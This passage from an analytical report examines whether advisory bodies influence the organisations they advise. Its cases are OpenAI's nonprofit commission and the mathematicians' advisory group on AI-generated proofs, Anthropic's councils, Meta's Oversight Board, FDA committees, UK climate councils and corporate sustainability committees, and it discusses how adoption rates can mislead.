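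The commission assumed that the nonprofit oversaw OpenAI, and focused its advice on making that oversight independent and well funded. It therefore did not directly ask the board to choose between keeping control and giving it up. A company could have adopted nearly all of the commission's ideas about grants whether or not the nonprofit kept control.

OpenAI's later structure leaves the nonprofit with real authority. The nonprofit is now called the OpenAI Foundation, and the business is OpenAI Group PBC, a public benefit corporation (a for-profit company with a stated public purpose). In September 2026 the Foundation said its board's Safety and Security Committee governs safety practices across both. This structure is closer to the commission's advice than to the plan Goldman described in April 2025.

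OpenAI's decision to keep nonprofit control still counts only as a matching outcome, and the case for crediting the commission with it is weak. Bonta had more power over OpenAI because he could withhold his approval, whereas the commission could only write a report. The petition, the former employees and Musk's lawsuit had also put pressure on OpenAI before the commission began its consultations. The members may have argued for nonprofit control in private, but their published advice was mainly about other things.

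The nonprofit's grants are a fairer test of the commission's influence, since the commission was asked about philanthropy. But much of its advice is too broad to reveal influence, because almost any large programme of grants would match it. The members recommended investing in education, health care, housing and civic groups, and OpenAI had already named health, education and public services as priorities when it appointed them.

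A few of the commission's proposals were specific enough to help show whether it influenced OpenAI. It wanted an emergency fund for struggling community organisations, term limits for the staff who award grants and an explicit rule that the nonprofit's executives would always be human. It also asked for an independent public report card a year later on how well OpenAI and its competitors were keeping their promises. OpenAI had little obvious reason of its own to adopt term limits or arrange a report card on itself, so either step would be much better evidence of influence than a large grant to a school.

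The commission delivered its report almost exactly on time and then ended because its work was done. Its members therefore had no continuing role from which to object if the board ignored them.

### Anthropic's councils

Anthropic announced a National Security and Public Sector Advisory Council on 27 August 2025. Intelligence Community News' *Anthropic unveils national security, public sector advisors* lists its 11 members, who come from both parties. They include two former senators, the Republican Roy Blunt and the Democrat Jon Tester; Patrick Shanahan, an acting defence secretary in the first Trump administration; David Cohen, a former deputy director of the CIA; and Dave Luber, a former head of cybersecurity at the National Security Agency. Two other members, Lisa Gordon-Hagerty and Jill Hruby, ran the agency responsible for US nuclear weapons under Trump and Biden respectively.

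The council's main task is to help Anthropic find uses of AI that strengthen the United States and its close allies, in fields such as cybersecurity, intelligence analysis and scientific research. Members are also supposed to deepen the company's partnerships with government and help develop industry standards for responsible use. Sriram of Reuters reports that these standards cover security, ethics and compliance. Members can therefore warn against particular uses, but their brief is mostly to find good ones.

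A month before Anthropic announced the council, it agreed a contract worth up to $200 million with the Pentagon to develop AI tools for defence. Unless Anthropic had consulted the members informally beforehand, their advice could affect only how it carried out this work and what it agreed to next.

The council may do more to change the government's behaviour than to change Anthropic's. Former senators and defence officials know how agencies buy technology and whom to approach about a problem. When Anthropic appointed them, two members, Josh Hodges and Mike Kuiken, were also serving on the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. A council like this could be very valuable to the company without changing its goals.

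However, its members' sympathies could make their objections unusually persuasive. If former leaders of the Pentagon and the CIA thought a military use of Claude was too dangerous, Anthropic could not dismiss them as opponents of the armed forces. Calvert and Myers saw this advantage in advice from people who share a decision maker's leanings. The members might also press Anthropic to relax a restriction that it wanted to keep. If Anthropic refused, it would be overriding its advisers, though many people who worry about AI would welcome the refusal.

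One member, Richard Fontaine, who runs the think tank Center for a New American Security, also belonged to Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has formal power over the company's board. If Anthropic ever followed his advice, it would be hard to tell whether his role as an adviser or as a trustee had influenced the company.

Anthropic's other council consists of economists who advise it on how AI affects work and the wider economy. Advice about research seldom requires a company to give up a product, so such a council could be influential without changing any major business decision. The most convincing evidence of influence would be that Anthropic had planned to withhold an embarrassing finding, for example about job losses, but published it because the economists insisted.

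## The mathematicians' group that advises OpenAI from outside

In September 2026 OpenAI approached several mathematicians about an external advisory board. They declined and set up their own group, which advises OpenAI but is not part of it. The group publishes its recommendations, and OpenAI has responded publicly to some of them, so the group's influence is easier to judge than that of OpenAI's council on well-being.

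### From protest to advisory group

On 11 September, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, signed a statement called *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They argued that AI companies damage the subject by using famous open problems as benchmarks, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Harvard Math Professor Joins Independent Group Advising AI Companies on Research Standards* (2026). Within 11 days, nearly 8,000 mathematicians had endorsed the statement.

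OpenAI was then testing a model it had begun training on 28 August. On 21 September the company announced in its *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* that the model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and more than 100 other long-standing problems. The speed had surprised OpenAI's own mathematicians, and the company was discussing how to prepare the field for the news.

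OpenAI approached outside mathematicians in response to the medallists' statement. Melanie Matchett Wood, a Harvard professor, told The Harvard Crimson that those approached did not want a special relationship with OpenAI and thought an independent group could serve mathematics better. OpenAI agreed, and the mathematicians invited others to join them. They announced the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI) in a guest post on the mathematician Terence Tao's blog, on the same day as OpenAI's news. The Institute for Advanced Study, a research centre in Princeton, hosts the group.

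AGMAI's *Announcing the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists nine members: François Charles of the École normale supérieure in Paris; Camillo De Lellis and Edward Witten of the Institute for Advanced Study; Timothy Gowers of the Collège de France and Cambridge; Martin Hairer of EPFL in Lausanne and Imperial College London; Nikhil Srivastava of Berkeley; Ulrike Tillmann of Oxford; Ravi Vakil of Stanford; and Wood. Gowers, Hairer and Witten have won the Fields Medal. Tillmann is a vice president of the International Mathematical Union, according to Gizmodo's *A New Declaration Warns AI Could Threaten the Foundations of Mathematics*.

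The advisers' standing matters to OpenAI because the company cannot make mathematicians read its proofs. Mathematicians decide which results to check, teach and build on, and thousands of them had just signed a protest. Much like the policy maker in Letterie and Swank's model, OpenAI faced a sceptical audience, although this one could not block a release.

### How its terms differ from a company board's

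| Term | Typical company board | AGMAI |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of members | The company picks them | OpenAI approached some, who invited the rest |
| Pay | Often a fee or shares | None |
| Recommendations | Usually private | Published on the group's website |
| Who receives advice | One company | Any AI company likely to affect mathematics significantly |
| Decision-making power | None | None |
| Confidentiality | Members sign an agreement | Only what Hairer calls "the obvious confidentiality requirements" |
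| Who can dismiss members | The company | Not OpenAI |

AGMAI has no more formal power than an ordinary advisory board, but its members can criticise OpenAI in public without resigning first. Hairer (2026) wrote in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI* that, apart from confidentiality requirements, they had signed nothing that limited what they could say or whom they could consult. He didn't spell out those requirements, which presumably cover unpublished results. The Institute provides the group's legal, technical and communications support, so the group doesn't depend on OpenAI for staff.

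However, the members still depend on OpenAI for information about its unreleased models. When they described their first task, they referred carefully to results that OpenAI "report have been produced" by its internal model. OpenAI also chose when to consult them. The model had already solved more than 100 problems by the time the group existed, so it was too late for the members to advise on whether OpenAI should attempt them.

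### Hairer's reasons and the critics' doubts

Hairer expected criticism for joining. He acknowledged that nine people could not represent all mathematicians, that AI companies could ignore their advice, and that the companies' publicity departments would spin it. He joined anyway, partly because AI companies had been publishing major results on their own websites, with poor scholarship and little effort at presentation. He argued that mathematicians could hardly complain afterwards if they refused to explain how to do better.

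Hairer also thought that mathematicians could not deal with questions about credit and human understanding by refusing to talk to the companies, and that a refusal would let OpenAI portray them as "out of touch luddites". Finally, the medallists' statement had called on the companies to help address the problems, and he thought it would be hypocritical to back out at the first chance to set up a channel to them.

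Hairer said there had already been "a lot of speculation" about the group's origins. He replied that the members were independent, that OpenAI had not contacted all of them, and that nobody else took part in their conversations. His answers suggest that critics suspected OpenAI of choosing or steering the group. The facts he gave make direct control unlikely, but OpenAI chose the first people to approach, and those people helped choose the others. Mathematicians who opposed any cooperation with AI companies were also unlikely to join.

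Jerome Buzzi raised a different doubt in a comment on Hairer's post. He wrote that if the companies had cared about academic standards, they could easily have hired mathematicians to help meet them. He thought mathematicians would do better to organise themselves and learn what the new tools could do. Buzzi has a point, because OpenAI already employed mathematicians and didn't need Fields medallists to tell it to cite earlier work. But employees can't easily publish a list of demands that outsiders can use to check their employer's conduct.

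### What the group recommended

AGMAI's first task was to advise OpenAI on how to release the model's results. AGMAI asked mathematicians for their views and received more than 600 replies. On 29 September, eight days after its launch, it published *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026). The members said a clear plurality of respondents supported the recommendations. A plurality can be less than a majority, and the people who replied may have had stronger views than those who didn't.

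In the document, the members first ask AI companies to stop testing advanced mathematical problems on models that other researchers cannot use. If companies continue anyway, the members say they should release significant results as soon as possible and help people understand them, but let the mathematical community lead that work.

AGMAI's practical advice depends on whether anyone understands the proof. A mathematician who fully understands a paper and takes responsibility for it should post it, submit it to a journal and give talks about it, as usual. For proofs that nobody yet understands, AGMAI asked the company to search the literature for related ideas, credit them, and have a model rewrite the proof with a friendly introduction and standard terminology.

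The group also wanted each result to come with the model's name, the prompts, a summary of the model's reasoning, the time taken and the estimated cost. It said companies should formalise proofs where possible, which means writing them in a language that lets a computer check them. After a mass release, companies should explain how they chose the problems and how many of similar difficulty the model had failed to solve. They should also pay for seminars and other work that helps people understand the results, but let existing nonprofit institutions distribute the money.

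The mathematician Capucci (2026) welcomed the advice, including the request not to do such testing at all. He also liked the group's view that companies would help mathematics more by giving all mathematicians fair access to their best models.

### What OpenAI did a week later

On 6 October OpenAI published results on 372 problems and said the model had fully solved 63% of them. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says the company had been consulting the group and had drawn on its advice and public recommendations. The table compares those recommendations with what OpenAI did or promised.

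| Recommendation | OpenAI's response | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Stop testing advanced problems on private models | Continued and defended the practice | Override |
| Release significant results as soon as possible | Released them within a week | Matching outcome |
| Credit related work and write clear papers | Promised further improvements in future releases | No public trace |
| Use a repository that no AI company controls | Used its own GitHub repository while exploring alternatives | Override |
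| Record later changes and make papers citable | Set up protocols for revisions and citations | Details only |
| Publish prompts, reasoning, time and cost for each result | Summarised the reasoning for ten results and estimated computing use | Details only |
| Formalise proofs as far as possible | Provided full computer-checked proofs for 42% and promised more | Matching outcome |
| Explain how it chose problems and how often it failed | Published statistics on attempted problems | Details only |
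| Fund human understanding through existing nonprofits | Promised to fund workshops, conferences and special programmes | Matching outcome |

The "details only" grades rely on OpenAI's statement that it used the group's advice. That statement is plausible, because OpenAI published several specific items from the group's list a week after the list appeared. But OpenAI also had a reason to credit a respected group, because many mathematicians were already angry about how it released results. It might have made some of the same changes in response to the medallists' statement alone. An earlier draft of OpenAI's release plan would help separate the group's influence from that of the wider protest.

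The most interesting sign of influence is that OpenAI published how many problems the model attempted. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the model produced its 372 results from about 4,000 problems, a rate of about 9%, compared with the 45% success rate OpenAI had announced earlier. The sets of problems may have differed in difficulty, so the rates don't show that the model got worse. But a company that cared only about publicity would have had little reason to publish numbers that made the lower rate so easy to calculate.

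OpenAI's response on prompts and reasoning was much weaker. Leech and colleagues found prompts and reasoning summaries for only ten of the proofs, less than 3% of the release, although the group had asked for them for every result. The company may have wanted to keep its methods from competitors, or a week may have been too short to prepare hundreds of summaries. It was more helpful about computing use, estimating that the average result took the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Leech and colleagues converted this very roughly to between $100 and $1,000.

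The protocols for revising papers soon proved useful. Within four days OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others. Leech and colleagues considered this normal for research at this level. The group had asked for changes to be recorded partly because readers need to know which version they are citing.

### Did the advice matter?

The day after the release, the Association for Human Mathematics (AHM, 2026), which wants research to centre on human understanding, accused OpenAI of ignoring the "central premise" of the advisory group's position by testing advanced problems on an internal model. Its statement called the release "a demonstration of power" and urged mathematicians to stop working with the company.

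AHM is right that OpenAI overrode the request to stop testing. In its announcement, OpenAI argued that it had to keep testing internal models on mathematics and other sciences to develop better tools for researchers. It also said it was working towards releasing the model behind the results, which would answer part of the group's objection to private testing. But OpenAI sells access to its models, so it would probably have wanted to release this one anyway.

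But AHM's statement leaves out how much of the group's advice covered what to do if testing continued. The group wanted significant results released as soon as possible, so OpenAI was following its advice by publishing them. Planning for continued testing made the document practical, but it also let OpenAI follow some of the advice and cite the group's name while rejecting its first request. Hairer had predicted that companies would use the group's words to suit themselves.

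Mathematicians disagreed about the release as a whole. The Straits Times' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’: Mathematics reels after new OpenAI release* (2026) describes excitement about the discoveries and alarm about peer review and the future of graduate study. The computer scientist Aaronson (2026) noted in *The Mathocalypse* that AHM spoke only for its own members, and was glad that researchers were pressing AI companies to behave better.

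Henry Wilton was among the harshest critics in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), a collection of mathematicians' first responses. He found that the papers varied wildly in quality, and he objected that OpenAI had not named their authors, submitted them to journals, or disclosed how it selected problems and how often it failed. OpenAI's statistics address at least part of the complaint about failures, but its announcement does not explain how it selected the problems. Wilton wanted more than the advisers did on journal submission, because the group had not asked OpenAI to submit papers that nobody yet understood.

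### Three more results in October

OpenAI took a different approach on 26 October, when *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* announced results in mathematics, computer science and physics. They included a proof of the Kakeya conjecture, which concerns how little room is needed to turn a needle. The company asked outside experts to act as "shepherds" and organise groups to study the results. The experts recommended three different release strategies. OpenAI described its manuscripts as "raw research data" that people still had to turn into scientific understanding.

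This was closer to AGMAI's advice than releasing hundreds of papers at once would have been. The group had asked companies to make sure that human understanding followed, and that was supposed to be the shepherds' job. But AGMAI had also said that AI companies should not direct this work, and OpenAI chose whom to ask. OpenAI attributed its changing approach to feedback from academic communities, which could include AGMAI, AHM and many individual critics, so the new approach counts as a matching outcome.

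The October results also confirm that OpenAI did not stop testing. On 18 October, 19 days after the group had asked companies to end the practice, its model found the proof that settled the Kakeya conjecture. OpenAI was willing to change how it published results, a relatively minor concession, but it would not give up a way to measure and demonstrate its models' abilities.

AGMAI was less than 11 weeks old in early December 2026, so it is too early to know whether OpenAI will keep consulting it. Axon's board lasted four years. AGMAI also advises on much narrower matters than how to develop AI safely. OpenAI could follow all the group's advice on publication, and even stop testing mathematical problems, and still build the same model. Wood declined to discuss wider limits on the industry when The Harvard Crimson asked, saying she was "not expert enough" to speak about AI systems in general.

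## How often published advice is followed

OpenAI has replied publicly to only one list of recommendations from the mathematicians. But Meta's Oversight Board, the US drug regulator's expert committees and governments' climate councils have published enough advice to show how often the recipients followed it. The reported rates range from 23% to 88%, partly because the people who calculated them defined following advice differently.

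### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, funds an Oversight Board that reviews its decisions about which posts to remove. The board began work in 2020 with well-known academics, media veterans and civil-society figures, according to Dawn's *Facebook board admits frustrations in oversight work*. In 2024 Meta promised the board at least $30 million a year for three years. The company has since added more, according to Reuters' *Meta commits extra funding to oversight board until 2028* (2026).

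The Oversight Board's decisions on individual posts bind Meta, according to its *Case Decisions and Policy Advisory Opinions*, but its recommendations about Meta's general rules are only advice. In September 2026 the board ordered Facebook to remove deepfakes of a Scottish councillor and a Muslim campaigner. It also called Meta's deepfake rules fundamentally inadequate and made nine recommendations (Constantin, 2026, *Oversight Board says Meta's deepfake rules are fundamentally inadequate*). Meta had to take down the deepfakes but could refuse all nine recommendations. Removing one video takes Meta almost no effort, whereas a new rule applies to billions of users.

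Meta and the Oversight Board each publish figures on how Meta responds to the board's recommendations. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) says the company had committed to "implementing or exploring the feasibility of implementing" 80% of the 326 recommendations it had answered by the end of 2025. The Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report Highlights Board's Impact in the Year of Elections* says that, of 317 recommendations since 2021, Meta had carried out, was working on or described as something it already did 74%. According to its *2024 Annual Report* (2025), the board uses its own method and asks Meta for proof that it has carried out a recommendation.

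Both definitions can overstate the effect of advice. A company that explores an idea may still reject it, and advice to do what the company already does can't have changed anything.

Meta's appendix tracking its work during the second half of 2025 is more informative. It has 89 entries, of which Meta marked 21 as complete, 49 as in progress, 17 as long-term and two as having no further updates. These numbers don't give an overall rate, because the appendix omits most of the 326 recommendations.

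"Complete" can also mean only that Meta has finished working on a recommendation, even if it has not fully carried it out. The board asked Meta to give researchers who had used CrowdTangle, a discontinued tool for tracking social media posts, quick access to its replacement. It would consider this done when Meta supplied a full list of the former users and showed that at least 75% of them had got access within three weeks. Meta refused to share the list, citing privacy, described a new application portal and marked the recommendation complete. The board also wanted a survey showing that at least 75% of researchers could carry on their work with the new tool. Meta's update described improvements and user feedback but no survey, and Meta again marked the item complete. Meta also labelled both recommendations "implementing in part", so it did not claim to have done everything the board asked.

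Some of the completed work also has another likely cause. After reviewing Donald Trump's suspension from Facebook, the board asked Meta to publish the number of account restrictions by region and country. Meta now publishes these figures for European Union countries in its Digital Services Act reports. Meta had to comply with that law anyway, so its reporting at best matches the board's request and may not have resulted from it.

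The board's successes include more specific notices to users whose posts Meta removes after a government report. *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2026) attributes this change to the board's guidance, so it counts as "details only". In 2024, Meta also adopted the board's recommendation to label AI-generated content. This was a larger change, but without a record of what Meta had already planned, it counts as a matching outcome.

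The adoption rate leaves out Meta's biggest recent decision on content moderation. In January 2025 Meta removed some of its restrictions on insults to women and gay people and said it would stop scanning for less severe violations. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said the earlier measures had led to "too many mistakes and too much censorship", but the company gave no data on error rates, according to The Star's *Meta’s oversight board rebukes company over policy overhaul* (2025). It is unclear whether Meta consulted the board first. The board made 17 recommendations about the overhaul in April, after the new rules had taken effect.

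Community Notes is a system in which users add context to misleading posts. In one recommendation, the board asked Meta to keep comparing the system's speed and accuracy with those of professional fact-checkers and to publish the results. At the end of 2025 Meta was still "assessing feasibility", a label that appears to count towards its 80%. That November the board accepted Meta's request for advice on expanding Community Notes beyond the United States. The board could therefore influence the expansion, but Meta had already introduced the system in the United States.

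### The FDA's advisory committees

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which medicines companies may sell. Before some decisions it asks a committee of outside experts, usually with patient and industry representatives, to vote. The agency does not have to follow the vote, but the law requires the meetings to be open except in exceptional cases, so outsiders can compare the advice with the decision.

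*Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* (Daval, Teng and colleagues, 2023) examined all 409 meetings of the FDA's human drug committees from 2010 to 2021. It left out ties, votes that a later vote replaced and meetings without a suitable vote. The FDA's action by November 2022 matched the majority vote in 262 of the remaining 298 cases (88%). The rate was almost identical for new drugs, new uses of existing drugs and safety measures.

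Other periods give similar results. As Daval and colleagues note, Zhang and colleagues (2019) found that the FDA went against 22% of votes between 2008 and 2015, and an earlier study found that it did so for 28% of votes on new drugs between 1997 and 2006. For 2017 to 2021, *Temporary FDA Advisory Committee Members, Recommendations, and Agency Actions, 2017-2021* found agreement in 75 of 88 cases (85%).

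Whether the FDA looks more or less cautious than its advisers depends on how long after their votes researchers count approvals. One year after the votes on new drugs, the FDA had not approved 22 drugs that its advisers supported and had approved eight that they opposed. Zhang and colleagues also found the FDA more cautious when they used a one-year limit. By November 2022 the pattern had reversed, with only five supported drugs still unapproved and 20 opposed drugs approved.

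Many of the FDA's late approvals after negative votes did not override its advisers. The median wait for approval was 700 days after a negative vote, compared with 74 days after a positive one, and new evidence may have arrived in the meantime. For example, advisers wanted the agency to wait for trial results before approving the cancer drug pembrolizumab for a type of breast cancer, and it did. They gave similar advice on two other cancer drugs, selinexor and olaparib, but the FDA approved both before the results came in. A simple comparison of votes and approvals can count all three as disagreements, although the FDA followed the advice on pembrolizumab.

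High agreement is also weak evidence of influence. Daval and colleagues suggest that advisers may persuade the FDA, predict what it was going to do anyway, or sit on committees that it has organised to favour the decision it wants. The study of temporary members is a limited test of the last possibility. About half the voters were temporary, and the FDA agreed with their majority 87.5% of the time, compared with 80.7% for permanent members. Choosing sympathetic temporary members could produce a gap in this direction, but the gap is small enough to be due to chance.

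The FDA has also consulted its advisers much less often, with meetings falling from 50 in 2012 to 18 in 2021. Its rate of agreement with them showed no clear trend over that period. Committees reviewed more than half of new drugs before approval in 2010 but only 6% in 2021, so an agreement rate for 2021 would leave out nearly all new drugs.

Cost, the pandemic and greater reliance on the agency's own staff could all explain the decline. *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence*, a research review, interprets it as partly strategic, with the FDA using committees to gain public legitimacy but avoiding calling them back before a controversial reversal. Two cases make this plausible. The FDA damaged its reputation when it approved the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab after a nearly unanimous committee vote against it. It also authorised a third dose of Pfizer's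 COVID-19 vaccine for the general population without reconvening the committee that had declined to endorse this a few months earlier. The decision rule for companies predicts that they will be similarly reluctant to ask their boards for advice.

### Governments' climate councils

Many governments have a council of experts to advise them on climate policy. The oldest is the UK's Climate Change Committee, created by the Climate Change Act of 2008. The committee reports on the country's progress every year, whether or not the government asks it to. Section 37 of the Act requires the government to put a response before Parliament, as it did for the 2022 report (UK government, 2023).

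*The policy impact of climate change advisory bodies* (Dudley, Holmes and colleagues, 2026) classified the government's written responses to the committee's recommendations from 2009 to 2020. The government responded to 592 of the 700 recommendations and accepted 23% of those 592, nearly always only in part. If the 108 without a response count as refusals, the acceptance rate falls to about 19%.

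Most of the other responses were rejections. CAST's *When do policymakers accept and reject policy recommendations?* (2025), a briefing on the same research, reports that the government rejected 47% of the recommendations on cutting emissions and gave a non-committal answer to another 31%. The figures for recommendations on adapting to climate change were 49% and 24%.

Recommendations on cutting emissions were more than four times as likely to succeed if they covered several sectors of the economy, and less likely to succeed if they included a target or deadline or concerned buildings. On adaptation, the government was less likely to reject advice that supported its existing policies. These patterns suggest the government preferred advice that committed it to little, though the researchers note that other factors also affected its responses.

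The government was nearly five times as likely to accept repeated recommendations on adaptation as new ones. CAST therefore advises councils to persist. But the committee may have repeated the proposals it thought had a chance, or events may have made the government more receptive in the meantime. Either way, a first refusal is not always final, and OpenAI's response to the mathematicians after one week may not be its last.

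In *The UK Climate Change Committee, 2009 to 2020*, Dudley (2023) combined a count of accepted recommendations with 36 interviews and concluded that the government's priorities and support from outside groups mattered more than how the committee framed its advice. Floods and other extreme weather could prompt officials to act on the advice directly. At other times the committee's ideas slowly changed how people in government thought. Interviews can reveal this slower influence, which the count misses, but officials may also credit a respected committee with ideas they would have reached without it.

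In October 2023 the government said it was "partly or fully acting" on 85% of the committee's priority recommendations, according to edie's *Government rubbishes CCC’s recommendations on airport expansions and fossil fuels*. That is far higher than 23%, but most of the action came from existing commitments, according to the Institution of Civil Engineers' *UK govt response to net zero lacks clarity, urgency*. In June 2023 the committee had found credible plans for only 25% of the emissions cuts the law required. The 85% covers different years from the 23% and a selected group of recommendations, so the government may have become more receptive. But the figure is probably higher mainly because "partly acting" is a very easy standard to meet.

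The UK's committee is also comparatively well funded. In *The role of independent bodies in climate governance*, Averchenkova (2018) put its average budget at £3.7 million a year, but warned that budget cuts and ministers' delays in approving new members could weaken it. Poorer councils have been harder to assess because most research has covered Europe. In November 2026 the World Resources Institute, a US research organisation, published *Strengthening Climate Advisory Councils in Chile, Guatemala, and Mexico* (Mischke-Reeds, 2026). It compares three long-established councils, using legal and policy documents and 43 interviews with council members, their staff, officials, academics and civil-society groups.

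*What It Takes for Climate Councils to Have Influence* (Higgins, 2026) explains the institute's conclusion that climate councils contribute to climate policy, but that weak institutional support causes practical problems that limit their influence. An earlier study by the institute, summarised in *Climate Advisory Bodies* (2022) by ICCN, the councils' international network, recommended an official mandate and adequate resources. Most councils already have the mandate. In a 2024 ICCN survey, 95% of members said they were established by law, so a mandate can't explain why some are much more influential than others. Differences in money and staff are a more plausible explanation, but many of the interviewees work for or with the councils and have reasons to favour larger budgets.

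### Why one rate misleads

The main figures look comparable until one reads the definitions.

| Record | Period | Advice counted | What counts as following it | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight Board, by Meta's count | To the end of 2025 | 326 recommendations that Meta answered | Meta agreed to carry it out or to explore doing so | 80% |
| Oversight Board, by its own count | From 2021, in the 2024 annual report | 317 recommendations | Meta did it, was working on it or said it already did it | 74% |
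| FDA committees, by Daval and colleagues' count | Votes from 2010 to 2021 | 298 votes | The FDA's action by November 2022 matched the vote | 88% |
| UK climate committee, by Dudley and colleagues' count | 2009 to 2020 | 592 recommendations with a response | The government accepted it in writing, at least in part | 23% |
| UK climate committee, by the government's count | 2023 | Priority recommendations | The government was at least partly acting on it | 85% |

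Even with a careful definition, a single adoption rate gives trivial and important advice the same weight. Suppose a board makes 80 recommendations that are easy for a company to follow and 20 that are difficult. If the company adopts 76 of the easy ones (95%) but only two of the difficult ones (10%), its overall rate is still 78%.

Advisers can raise the rate by asking for less. If the board in this example drops ten of its costly recommendations because it expects a refusal, and the company adopts one of the remaining ten, the rate rises to 77 out of 90, or 86%, but the company makes one costly change instead of two. Advisers who want to look effective, or to stay on good terms with the company, have a reason to do this, and outsiders will never see the advice they dropped.

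The rate also includes changes the company would have made anyway. If it had already planned 60 of the 76 easy changes, the original board affected at most 18 decisions out of 100.

An advisory body with a low rate can therefore have more influence than one with a high rate. A council that makes 50 costly recommendations and gets ten of them adopted has a rate of 20%, but has obtained five times as many costly changes as the board with 78%. The UK's climate committee may be an example, since much of what it recommends is expensive. None of these records classifies advice by its cost to the recipient, so nobody knows how common the problem is. Estimating each recommendation's cost before the recipient replies would be more useful than calculating another overall percentage.

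### What carries over to AI companies

Most AI companies' councils publish neither their advice nor the company's response, so outsiders can't calculate how often the advice is followed. A company could announce its own rate, but the UK government's 85% shows how high that rate can be when the recipient decides what counts as following advice. The mathematicians' published recommendations are more useful than a self-reported rate because readers can check each one against what OpenAI did.

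The FDA's 88% rate is a poor guide to what an AI company would do, because the FDA, unlike a company dropping a product, loses no revenue when it follows advice to reject a drug. Meta is the closest comparison because it is a technology company that pays a board of prominent outsiders and responds publicly to every recommendation. Meta has made real changes to its notices and labels, but it has also marked many recommendations "complete" after carrying them out only in part.

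A legal duty to reply would give outsiders a better record, because it forces the recipient to take a position and makes overrides easier to find. It can also make overriding advice riskier. Averchenkova warned that the UK government could face a court challenge if it did not follow the climate committee's advice more carefully. AI companies have no comparable duty to their advisory boards. Meta replies to its board anyway, and OpenAI chose which of the mathematicians' requests to address.

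The UK government rejected nearly half of the advice it answered, and many of its other replies made no commitment. A duty to reply doesn't help when advisers are never asked. The FDA can hold fewer meetings of its advisers, whereas the UK's climate committee reports every year whether or not ministers want it to. For an AI company, the equivalent would be a council with the right to review every major release in its field and publish its opinion before the launch. Norway's Council on Ethics could similarly choose its cases and publish its advice, until parliament removed its power to recommend exclusions.

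## Statistical studies of companies with advisory and oversight committees

Counts of accepted advice leave out companies that have no advisers. Comparing companies with and without advisory boards could show whether the boards make a difference, but nobody appears to have published such a comparison for AI companies. The AI Company Data Initiative's *Responsible AI in Practice* (2026) has 100,000 data points on almost 3,000 companies in 11 sectors, but they come from a pilot year, so they can't yet show how companies change after appointing advisers. *Ethics and AI Startups* (2021), by TPRI, a research group at Boston University, reports that 58% of the AI start-ups it surveyed had ethical principles. It examines how such principles affect business results but doesn't test whether they prevent harm.

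Most research on other industries concerns committees of directors. Many large companies have a corporate social responsibility (CSR) or sustainability committee, which oversees matters such as pollution and workplace safety. Its members have legal authority that outside advisers lack. But in most countries these committees are optional, and companies may form them partly for show, so researchers have to ask much the same question as they do about advisory boards, which is whether they influence what companies do.

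### Do committees change what companies do?

Two early studies cast doubt on the influence of such committees. *Environmental Performance and Executive Compensation* (Berrone and Gomez-Mejia, 2009) used data on 469 US firms to study chief executives' pay in polluting industries. Good environmental performance raised pay. The researchers expected this link to be stronger in firms with an environmental committee or an explicit policy of paying for environmental results, but it was not, and they concluded that these arrangements were merely symbolic. Because directors control executive pay, the lack of a visible effect on it is some evidence that the committees had little influence, although a committee could reduce pollution in other ways.

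Rodrigue, Magnan and Cho (2013), in *Is Environmental Governance Substantive or Symbolic?*, studied environmental performance itself in firms from environmentally sensitive industries. They reasoned that substantive governance would improve performance, while symbolic governance would make a firm look committed without changing its operations. Their results were mostly consistent with symbolic governance.

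A much larger recent study, *Corporate Social Responsibility Committee* (Chu, Li and Zou, 2025), found improvements in carbon emissions and workplace safety. It examined more than 18,000 listed firms in 71 countries between 2002 and 2018, about a tenth of which had a CSR committee. It compared each firm with itself at other times, allowing for worldwide trends and changes in the firm's size, profits and board. Carbon emissions were 8.8% lower in the third year after a firm formed a committee, but the differences in the first two years were too small to rule out chance. Injuries and deaths per million hours worked were 5% to 8% lower in each of the three years.

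Chu and colleagues also found changes that could explain these improvements. Within a year of forming a committee, firms had more environmental and social policies, more staff training and more executive pay tied to sustainability targets. The fall in emissions was larger in industries where environmental problems matter most and in countries with better environmental records. The researchers concluded that the committees were more than symbolic, but warned that a firm may form a committee as part of a wider plan to become more sustainable, and that the plan could have caused the improvements.

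Orazalin, Ntim and Malagila (2023), in *Board Sustainability Committees, Climate Change Initiatives, Carbon Performance, and Market Value*, found nearly the opposite in 592 firms from 35 countries between 2002 and 2019. After they adjusted for size, sector, country and other differences, firms with a committee emitted about 19% more than firms without one in the same year, and about 10% more two years later. They interpreted this as a sign of greenwashing, with firms using committees to look good while their emissions stayed high.

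The two studies made different comparisons. Orazalin and colleagues mainly compared firms with other firms, so they could not tell whether a committee came before or after high emissions. Heavy polluters have more reason to form a committee. Chu and colleagues found CSR committees most often in utilities, chemicals, and oil, gas and coal, and the same pressure probably applies to the heaviest polluters within an industry. High emissions may therefore explain why a firm has a committee, rather than show that it failed. Comparing a firm with its own past removes this problem, although another remains.

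### How a crisis can make a board look effective

Companies often appoint advisers during a crisis, and many crises ease without them. Suppose a company normally gets 100 complaints a month. After a scandal the number jumps to 160, the company appoints a board of well-known outsiders, and complaints fall to 110. The company could truthfully announce that complaints had fallen by 50 since it appointed the board. But if complaints also jumped to 160 and fell to 110 at other companies that appointed nobody, the board had no effect.

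The same figures give three different answers, depending on the comparison:

| Compare the company with | Calculation | Apparent effect of the board |
|---|---|---|
| Itself during the crisis | 110 − 160 | 50 fewer complaints |
| Ordinary companies that had no crisis | 110 − 100 | 10 more complaints |
| Companies that had the same crisis but appointed no board | 110 − 110 | None |

Only the last comparison is fair. If the figure for companies without boards had fallen only to 130, the board's effect would have been a reduction of 20, because 30 of the 50 would have happened anyway. Companies that appoint boards differ from the others before the board has done anything, a problem researchers call selection.

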